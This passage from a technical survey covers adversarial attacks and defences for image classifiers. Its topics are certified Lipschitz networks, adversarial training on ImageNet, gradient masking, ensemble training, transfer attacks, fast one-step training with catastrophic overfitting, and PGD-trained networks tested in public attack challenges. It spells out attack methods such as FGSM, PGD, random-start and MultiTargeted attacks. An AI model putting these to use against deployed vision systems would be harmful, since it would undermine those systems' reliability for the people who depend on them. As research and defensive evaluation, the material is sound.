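| LipNeXt (2026), larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
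| LipNeXt (2026), extra training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The extra training images came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

These budgets fall within the range of the Parseval tests. At r = 0.5, an ℓ2 change of 36/255 corresponds to about 46 dB and one of 108/255 to about 36 dB. Under one attack at 45 dB, the CIFAR-10 Parseval network scored 90.40%, higher than any certified figure in the table. The 81.7% for the largest LipNeXt is guaranteed for every ℓ2 change within the budget, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

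The networks in the table are less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Cisse and colleagues scored 95.63%, about 11 points more than the best network in the table without extra images and 3 points more than the best with them. The gap is wider on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, where the largest LipNeXt reached 63.6% clean accuracy with extra images, against 79.70% for the ordinary network of 2017. That LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 55.2% at 36/255 and 28.3% at 108/255.

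Designers can also trade clean accuracy for larger certified radii. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among networks trained without extra images. Training with a loss that requires a larger lead for the correct class reduces accuracy on difficult images but increases the certified radius on easy ones.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained another version for a budget of 1, which reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. LiResNet had reached 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy at that budget, so progress has been quick, but ordinary ImageNet networks were already close to 80% clean accuracy in 2016. Even a budget of 1 is small for images this size. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes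 each value by about two thirds of a brightness step.

These methods still mostly do not extend to transformers, the dominant design for large models. A transformer's attention layers multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Researchers have built modified attention layers that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

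## Adversarial training on ImageNet and the transfer tests that exposed its weakness

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues then applied it to ImageNet. Their network resisted one-step attacks almost completely but had almost no resistance to multi-step ones. They argued that it should still be fairly safe from attackers who did not have its weights. Transfer tests in 2017 contradicted this, for a reason that applies to one-step adversarial training in general.

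### The ImageNet recipe

Kurakin and colleagues trained a convolutional network called Inception v3 on 50 machines, each working on 32 images at a time. In every batch, the program replaced 16 of the 32 images with adversarial versions computed from the current weights, and minimised

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(\theta,x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\Big)$$

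Here m = 32 is the batch size, k = 16 is the number of adversarial images in the batch, and λ = 0.3 is the weight of each adversarial image relative to a clean one. Adversarial images made up half of the batch but only 23% of the total weight. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to mix clean and adversarial images in one batch, because batch normalisation rescales values using the batch's own statistics.

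The training attack was a variant of FGSM. Instead of moving away from the true label, it takes one step towards the label that the network rates least likely, y_LL:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

Training with a fixed ε made the network robust only to perturbations of that size. Training therefore used a new random ε for every image, between 0 and 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, with small values more likely than large ones.

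The table gives accuracy under three white-box attacks. The multi-step least-likely attack repeats the training attack in small steps, and the basic iterative method instead moves the image away from its true label.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely label | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step, least likely label | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
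| Multi-step, least likely label | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Multi-step, least likely label | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative method | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, less than four points below the network's clean accuracy of 77.6%. It lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. But accuracy under the multi-step version of the same attack rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%, and under the basic iterative method the defended network did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

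In the one-step results, the defended network was also more accurate at ε = 8 than at ε = 2. This is a warning sign that is easier to notice in hindsight, because an attacker with the larger budget can make every change that the smaller one allows.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples. This took much more computation but did not make the networks robust. They suspected that the networks were too small, and tested versions with between half and twice the usual number of filters. The widest were nearly as accurate under one-step attacks as on clean images, but none came close to its clean accuracy under multi-step attacks.

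### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found a further problem with training on FGSM examples. The trained network was more accurate on FGSM examples at ε = 16 (87.0%) than on clean images (76.6%).

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change to the image, and a network trained on many such changes can learn to recognise the label from the change itself. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified the adversarial image correctly when the attacker used the true label, but wrongly when the attacker did not. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 MNIST network also leaked labels, but only 79 in 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among its many errors.

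The remedy is an attack that never uses the true label. Training and testing with the least likely label gave 72.0% accuracy on adversarial images at ε = 16 and 77.3% on clean images, so accuracy was lower under attack, as expected. Training with a random label worked about as well. Training on images moved away from the network's own predicted label was less effective. In a shorter run, it gave 40.0% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues recommended using the predicted label for testing rather than training.

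The attack's use of the true label probably does not fully explain label leaking. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on least-likely-label examples only. It scored 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16/255, higher than its 92.3% on clean images, although the training attack had never used the true label. They compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient a few brightness steps further along the FGSM direction, and found that the two pointed slightly against each other. Moving further in that direction therefore reduced the loss. On this account, label leaking is mostly a sign that training has made the gradient at the clean image misleading.

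### The argument for indirect protection

Kurakin and colleagues based their case for safety against attackers without access to the model on transfer rates between four undefended ImageNet networks. They took examples that fooled one network at ε = 16 and counted how many also fooled another. The share was 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for the basic iterative method, and only 9% to 15% for the multi-step least-likely attack.

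An attacker without the weights therefore seemed to have no good option, because the defended network resists the one-step examples that transfer well, and the multi-step examples that defeat it rarely transfer. The paper concluded that this gives "indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks".

The claim that the network resists one-step examples is weak because Kurakin and colleagues had shown it only for examples computed from the defended network's own gradients. An attacker without access to that network would use another network's gradients.

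### A second way to make the loss small

Florian Tramèr and five colleagues, Kurakin and Goodfellow among them, ran the missing test in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They began with a theoretical point. A flexible network can reach a small loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by gradient masking, so that FGSM picks a harmless change although harmful ones exist:

$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

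They call this the degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

A one-pixel image shows how this works. Suppose ε is 1 and the loss rises slightly as δ increases from 0, then falls to zero at δ = 1. In the other direction, the loss reaches 3 at δ = −1. The gradient at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is zero. Training on that point therefore has no loss to reduce, and the adversarial example at δ = −1 remains.

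Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in Kurakin's network. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack caused 19% as much loss as a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% as much on the adversarially trained one. The directions of the two attacks were also less similar on the adversarially trained network, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. Its gradients pointed the wrong way, but they were larger than the ordinary network's, with an average length of 0.17 against 0.10, whereas defensive distillation makes gradients vanish.

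Examples computed on the defended network were also weaker against other networks. They gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from an ordinary Inception v3. This suggests that the defended network had not only learned to recognise FGSM's changes, because those changes should then have stayed harmful to other networks.

### Transferred examples and a random first step

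A transfer attack avoids the misleading gradients by using another network's. Tramèr and colleagues also designed a white-box attack that avoids them, called R+FGSM. It moves every pixel up or down at random by α, and only then computes a gradient and uses the rest of the budget:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z),\qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

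The entries of z are random numbers with a normal distribution, and α is ε/2. In the one-pixel example, the random step lands at −0.5 half the time. The loss there rises to the left, so the gradient step then reaches the adversarial example at −1.

The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 16/256. All the attacks target the least likely label. The team trained Inception-ResNet v2, a larger network, in the same way.

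| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| White-box, one step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| White-box, random step then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| White-box, two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

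The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 36.3% on adversarial examples transferred from Inception v4 and 26.6% on examples computed with full knowledge of the network itself. Transferred examples had also caused more errors in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST results, but the gap on ImageNet was more than five times as large.

Adversarial training still helped against transferred examples, but far less than the white-box test suggested. It cut Inception v3's error by 43 percentage points under the white-box one-step attack and by 7.5 points on examples transferred from Inception v4.

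The random step had the largest effect. It raised the white-box error of Kurakin's network from 26.6% to 64.8% with a single gradient computation, and beat an attack that computed two gradients. For this network, the gradient at the clean image was less useful than a random direction. On the ordinary networks and the defended Inception-ResNet, two gradient steps worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step, so the masking was strongest in Kurakin's network. But the random step is little help to an attacker without access to the network. Adding it made examples from Inception v4 fool Kurakin's network less often, on 31.4% of images.

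MNIST networks of three designs behaved the same way. A fourth design, which randomly ignored some input pixels during training, did not, perhaps because ignoring pixels varied the perturbations it trained on.

### Ensemble adversarial training

A network's weights influence the attack it trains on, so training can weaken the attack. Ensemble adversarial training therefore takes some of its examples from other networks, which were trained earlier and stay fixed. Changing the weights of the network in training cannot weaken these examples. For each batch, the program randomly picks either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, and replaces half of the images with one-step examples from that source. The method can also require less computation per batch, because the program can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance.

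Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with examples transferred from networks that had not been used in training. They ran five attacks, some one-step and some multi-step, on several source networks and recorded the highest error.

| Network | Training | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
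| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the worst transfer error of Inception v3 from 40.8% to 34.0% but raised its error on clean images by 1.6 points. The Inception-ResNet did better, with a transfer error less than seven points above its clean error, and later led the first round of a public contest. Adding a third fixed network brought almost no further gain.

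Gradient masking also decreased. The one-step attack reached 13% to 18% of the multi-step loss on the Inception v3 networks, up from 7%. But the networks were no more robust to an attacker with the weights, since multi-step attacks and the random-step attack caused about as many errors as on Kurakin's network. This does not contradict the paper's claims, because it presents ensemble training as a defence only against attackers without the weights.

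The results on MNIST were less consistent. For one convolutional design, training with three fixed networks halved the worst transfer error, from 29.3% to 14.5%. For a fully connected design, training with one fixed network raised the worst error from 32.5% to 38.6%, and training with three lowered it only to 29.8%.

### Stronger transfer attacks

Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error that a future transfer attack can cause, but the bound is useful only if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the attacks used in training. This assumption seemed reasonable in their own tests, where plain FGSM transferred best, multi-step examples transferred poorly, and attacking several source networks at once did not help.

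*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced a multi-step attack that carries part of each step's direction over to the next, which makes the path less dependent on the details of one network. The paper reports success rates of about 60% against adversarially trained ImageNet networks, including the ensemble-trained ones. For each target, the attacker computed examples on six other networks together. Some of those six were also defended, which probably helped.

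Later attackers could fool defended networks without using them to craft the adversarial examples. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) smoothed the gradients of four ordinary networks and fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) reported an average success rate of 94.6% against three robust networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability by Stable Diffusion* (2023) reported success rates of 95.2% and 94.4% on the two versions of Inception v3 that Tramèr's team had released, and 89.0% on the team's Inception-ResNet. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reported rates between 92.8% and 98.5% on adversarially trained networks.

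These success rates are not directly comparable with the 2017 error rates because each team chose its own images and settings, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain. Ensemble training gave real protection against the transfer attacks of early 2017 but very little against later ones.

### Cascade adversarial training

Na and colleagues found another gap in the argument for indirect protection. Multi-step examples do transfer if the attacker's network was trained the same way as the target, and an attacker who knows the defence can train such a network. They trained a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with Kurakin's method and attacked it at ε = 16/255. It correctly classified 55.8% of the multi-step examples from an ordinary network, but only 28.5% of those from a second network trained with Kurakin's method.

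Their own method, cascade adversarial training, uses this fact by training a new network on multi-step examples from an already defended network and one-step examples from the new network itself. They also added a penalty on the distance between a clean image and its adversarial version in the network's last hidden layer. The next table gives accuracy for 110-layer CIFAR-10 networks under white-box attacks.

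| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 16 | Multi-step, ε = 2 | Multi-step, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin's method | 92.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 21.1% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 33.4% |
| Cascade with penalty | 91.5% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 42.5% |

Accuracy under FGSM fell as accuracy under the multi-step attack rose, as expected if part of the resistance to FGSM came from masked gradients. The gain against the multi-step attack is substantial, but ε = 4 is only half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Na and colleagues also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on 100 images. Even against the best cascade network, it found adversarial examples within ε = 4 for 85 of them.

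### One-step training with a random start

By 2018 most researchers thought that robustness required training on multi-step examples. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, disagreed. They kept one gradient step and changed where it starts:

$$\delta_0\sim\text{uniform on }[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon],\qquad \delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y))\big)$$

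Each pixel gets its own random starting value, and the step size α is 1.25ε. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
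| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| 7-step PGD | 2/255 or similar | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Without the random start, or with a step large enough to push every pixel to the edge of the budget, the network had no robustness. With the random start and a moderate step, its accuracy under attack was 46.06%. PGD training on the same fast schedule was 4.6 points better, though it took more than five times as long, so the figures do not quite support Wong and colleagues' description of their method as just as effective.

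The robustness is real. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues used the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues to compute the true robust accuracy of small networks at ε = 0.1, which was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Because the method is exact, gradient masking cannot inflate these figures.

On ImageNet, their network kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255, after 12 hours of training on four consumer GPUs. Kurakin's network had kept 29.1% at the same budget, under a different multi-step attack. But clean accuracy was 60.9% instead of 77%. The budget was also only an eighth of the 16/255 at which Kurakin's results had looked strong.

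Wong and colleagues also named catastrophic overfitting. They found that a network can be moderately robust and then lose that robustness within a couple of passes through the data, and that a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch can detect the collapse. Stopping training at that point preserved 38.86% robust accuracy for FGSM without a random start. Earlier researchers who tested only the finished network would have found no robustness, even if the network had some earlier in training.

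### Why a similar recipe had failed on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training with a random step in 2017. Their MNIST network correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples. Wong and colleagues repeated the training method at ε = 0.3, changing one part at a time and running each version ten times.

| Random start for each pixel | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD |
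|---|---|---|
| +0.15 or −0.15 (Tramèr's recipe) | 0.15 | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| +0.15 or −0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 (Wong's recipe) | 0.30 | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

Most of the difference comes from the attack's starting point. In Tramèr's recipe, a pixel moves by 0.15 and then by another 0.15 in the same or the opposite direction, so it ends up changed by exactly 0.3 or not at all. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network becomes robust to those values only. The huge spread between runs also matters, because the 18.0% came from one network and lies well within that spread, so a repeat could have given a much better or much worse figure. Tramèr and colleagues also trained for 100 passes through the data, twice as long as Wong's recipe lasted in a later MNIST test.

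Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, rejected the idea that varied perturbations are what matters. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD but pushed every pixel change to exactly +ε or −ε. Accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so intermediate values were unnecessary. They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. For an image with d values, its typical ℓ2 length is

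$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, FGSM with a random start produces a perturbation about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. With early stopping in both runs, training with plain FGSM steps of 7/255 gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

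This explanation is convincing for CIFAR-10 but does not account for the MNIST table. If the gradient's sign is unrelated to the random start, Tramèr's perturbations, which failed, have about 71% of the length of a full FGSM step, and Wong's have about 82%. On MNIST, where ε is large and most pixels are nearly black or white, the variety of the perturbations probably does matter.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also showed that the random start only slightly increased the perturbation size that FGSM training could handle. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was zero again. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which keeps the loss close to linear within the perturbation budget.

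### Recent work on catastrophic overfitting

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty fast adversarial training methods using the same network, schedule and data. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, with the spread over three runs. N-FGSM starts from noise that can exceed the perturbation budget, and LIET removes label information during training.

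| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM does not score zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD attacks during training, which is a form of early stopping. The best one-step methods now come within half a point of PGD training in well under half the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of smaller ImageNet pictures, LIET scored 19.88% and PGD training 19.77%. But a one-step method can do well on one dataset and poorly on another, as NuAT did when it scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 and only 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet.

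Researchers still disagree about what triggers the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, reports that before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few abnormal adversarial examples instead of raising it. The same thing happens in the one-pixel example of the degenerate minimum. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the disappearance of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a hidden trigger pattern.

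The most detailed record of a collapse is in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026). Pan saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout, at 44% to 46%.

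Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged ones to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the way, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Pan concludes that the weights drift sideways because nothing in the training loss pushes them back. This fits with there being two minima with similar training losses. But the training loss may distinguish the two sets of weights more than the 7.5% figure suggests. Pan's training used heavily smoothed labels, which keep the loss above roughly 1.5, while random guessing gives a loss of only 2.3, so a 7.5% change is a fair part of the available range. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% during the collapse, which suggests that the one-step objective did improve.

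To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Combined with a new training loss, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and none of four runs collapsed, compared with two of four without the resets. Four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. The method is also sensitive to when the reset happens. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later and ended at 7.94%. Resets do not fix plain FGSM training, because its averaged weights eventually drift as well.

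A weak multi-step test can also fail to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, although the ten-step attack defeated the network. In another of Pan's runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images collapsed.

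## Training against strong multi-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues had trained ImageNet networks on multi-step adversarial examples, but the networks did not become robust. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tried the same approach on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using PGD as the training attack. Their networks stayed fairly accurate under every attack the team tried within the perturbation budget used in training, and later attacks have lowered that accuracy by only a few percentage points.

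### The algorithm and its cost

Each update of the weights has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image, with a random start within the budget ε and then k signed gradient steps of size α, clipping after each one.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using only the perturbed images, and take an ordinary training step.

During training, PGD approximates the inner maximum of the min-max objective. It runs once per image in each batch, without restarts, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

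| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Attack steps k | 40 | 7 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 2/255 |
| Farthest a pixel can move from its random start | 0.4 | 14/255 |
| Gradient computations per update | 41 | 8 |

Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per update, and FGSM training needs two. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

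### Restarting the attack 100,000 times

The method works only if the local maxima that PGD finds have nearly as high a loss as the worst perturbation. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of test images, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget for each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

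The attack runs ended at many different local maxima of the loss, about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4, compared with 3.5 between opposite corners of the region. The final losses for each image were still very close, with no outliers. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The final losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

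Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that a network that resists PGD will resist every first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They compared this to modern cryptography, which is designed to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. The conjecture allows for isolated maxima with much higher loss, as long as gradient methods can't find them.

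The experiment shows only that PGD is consistent, because all 100,000 runs used the same rule to increase the same loss. A different gradient attack might still do better. The study also measured the loss rather than whether the classifier's prediction changed, so attacks that maximise some other function of the network's scores are an important test of the conjecture.

### Accuracy under each attack

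The table gives the main results. The Carlini and Wagner loss is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the true label's score. PGD maximises it here instead of cross-entropy. For the transfer attacks, Mądry and colleagues trained a second copy of the network in the same way, starting from different random weights.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
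| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD with more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on the Carlini and Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| FGSM, transferred from the second copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |
| PGD, transferred from the second copy | 96.0% | 64.2% |

These results pass the usual checks for gradient masking. More attack steps lower accuracy, and white-box attacks lower it further than attacks transferred from the second copy. The one exception is that FGSM examples from an MNIST network of another design reduced accuracy to 95.4%, which is lower than under white-box FGSM by only about 20 of the 10,000 test images.

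Restarts strengthened the attack on MNIST, where one 40-step run left 93.2% accuracy and the best of 20 such runs left 90.4%. One run was therefore not enough, even though the landscape study had found similar losses across runs. If an image's final losses are close to the level at which the label changes, small differences between runs decide whether the attack succeeds.

On CIFAR-10, PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained network hardly affected the defended network, which still classified 86.0% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% when the examples came from a substitute network also trained with PGD, so an attacker without the defended network's weights does better by training such a substitute.

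### Public attack challenges

Mądry's team also invited outsiders to attack their networks. They published the training code and the network design but kept the weights secret, so the first round allowed only transfer attacks. They posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file so that outsiders could later check that the network had not been swapped. In late 2017 they released the weights and opened a ranking of white-box attacks.

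*mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) records the results of the MNIST round. The strongest transfer attack used AdvGAN, which trains a second network to produce perturbations, and reduced accuracy to 92.76%. The next strongest, by Florian Tramèr, used PGD examples computed on three adversarially trained copies and reduced accuracy to 93.54%. Both outside attacks were considerably stronger than the organisers' own best transfer attack, which had reduced accuracy to 96.08%.

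White-box attacks improved more slowly. The organisers' strongest opening attack, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021, almost four years later, the best entry had reduced it to 88.00%, fooling the model on 162 more of the 10,000 images. Using 50 restarts instead of a single 100-step run had made a bigger difference, lowering accuracy from 92.52% to 89.62%.

*cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists the organisers' own transfer attack as the strongest against its CIFAR-10 model, reducing accuracy to 63.39%. White-box accuracy fell from 47.04% under 20-step PGD in December 2017 to 44.71% in August 2018.

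Such small declines are strong evidence for the defence, because many of the entrants were specialists with full access to the weights. The figures are still only upper bounds on true robustness.

### Gradient attacks that beat plain PGD

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found a weakness in plain PGD. Suppose an image has one adjustable value and two possible wrong labels. Moving the value right raises the first wrong label's score, but never enough to overtake the true label within the budget, while moving it left lets the second wrong label overtake the true label. An attack that tries to increase the highest wrong score moves in whichever direction raises that score from its starting point, so one random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time.

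Gowal and colleagues' attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately for each wrong label and maximises that label's score minus the true label's score. In the example, two runs always succeed. They prove that one run per wrong label is enough for any classifier whose scores are linear within the budget. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, plain PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the possible attacks, but only 92.39% when just one wrong label was reachable. Plain PGD is therefore weakest on good classifiers, which have few reachable wrong labels and are the ones researchers most want to test.

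The next table gives accuracy after very long attacks. The PGD column uses tuned settings and 1,000 steps, with 1,800 restarts on MNIST and 180 on CIFAR-10. The third network comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose TRADES method is a variant of PGD training.

| Network | Earlier published PGD figure | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Worst case over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
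| Mądry, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 45.21% | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 56.53% | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

MultiTargeted beat tuned PGD by about half a percentage point on both CIFAR-10 networks but did slightly worse on MNIST, where the loss is less smooth and the number of restarts matters more. On CIFAR-10, extra restarts of plain PGD barely helped, and MultiTargeted with one restart per wrong label did better than plain PGD with hundreds of restarts. The landscape study could not rule out this possibility, that all runs of one attack give similar results while another gradient attack finds more adversarial examples.

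The choice of loss can also change a comparison between defences. Gowal and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained ImageNet networks of the same basic design, one with added blocks meant to remove noise. The network with these blocks seemed more robust under plain PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

Changing the loss partway through a run also makes PGD stronger. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that a CIFAR-10 network from Andriushchenko and Flammarion was 46.62% to 47.62% accurate when PGD used one of three losses throughout, and 44.50% accurate when it alternated between all three.

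The conjecture is therefore false if it means that plain PGD with cross-entropy finds every adversarial example that a gradient attack can find. It is still a good approximation, because better gradient attacks have usually lowered the accuracy of PGD-trained networks by one to three percentage points. Training against one-step attacks gave far less protection.

### Small networks that learn one answer

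Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training needs larger networks than ordinary training. On MNIST they started with a tiny network, with two filters in the first layer, four in the second and 64 units after that, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits when trained on clean images, but gave every image the same label when trained with PGD.

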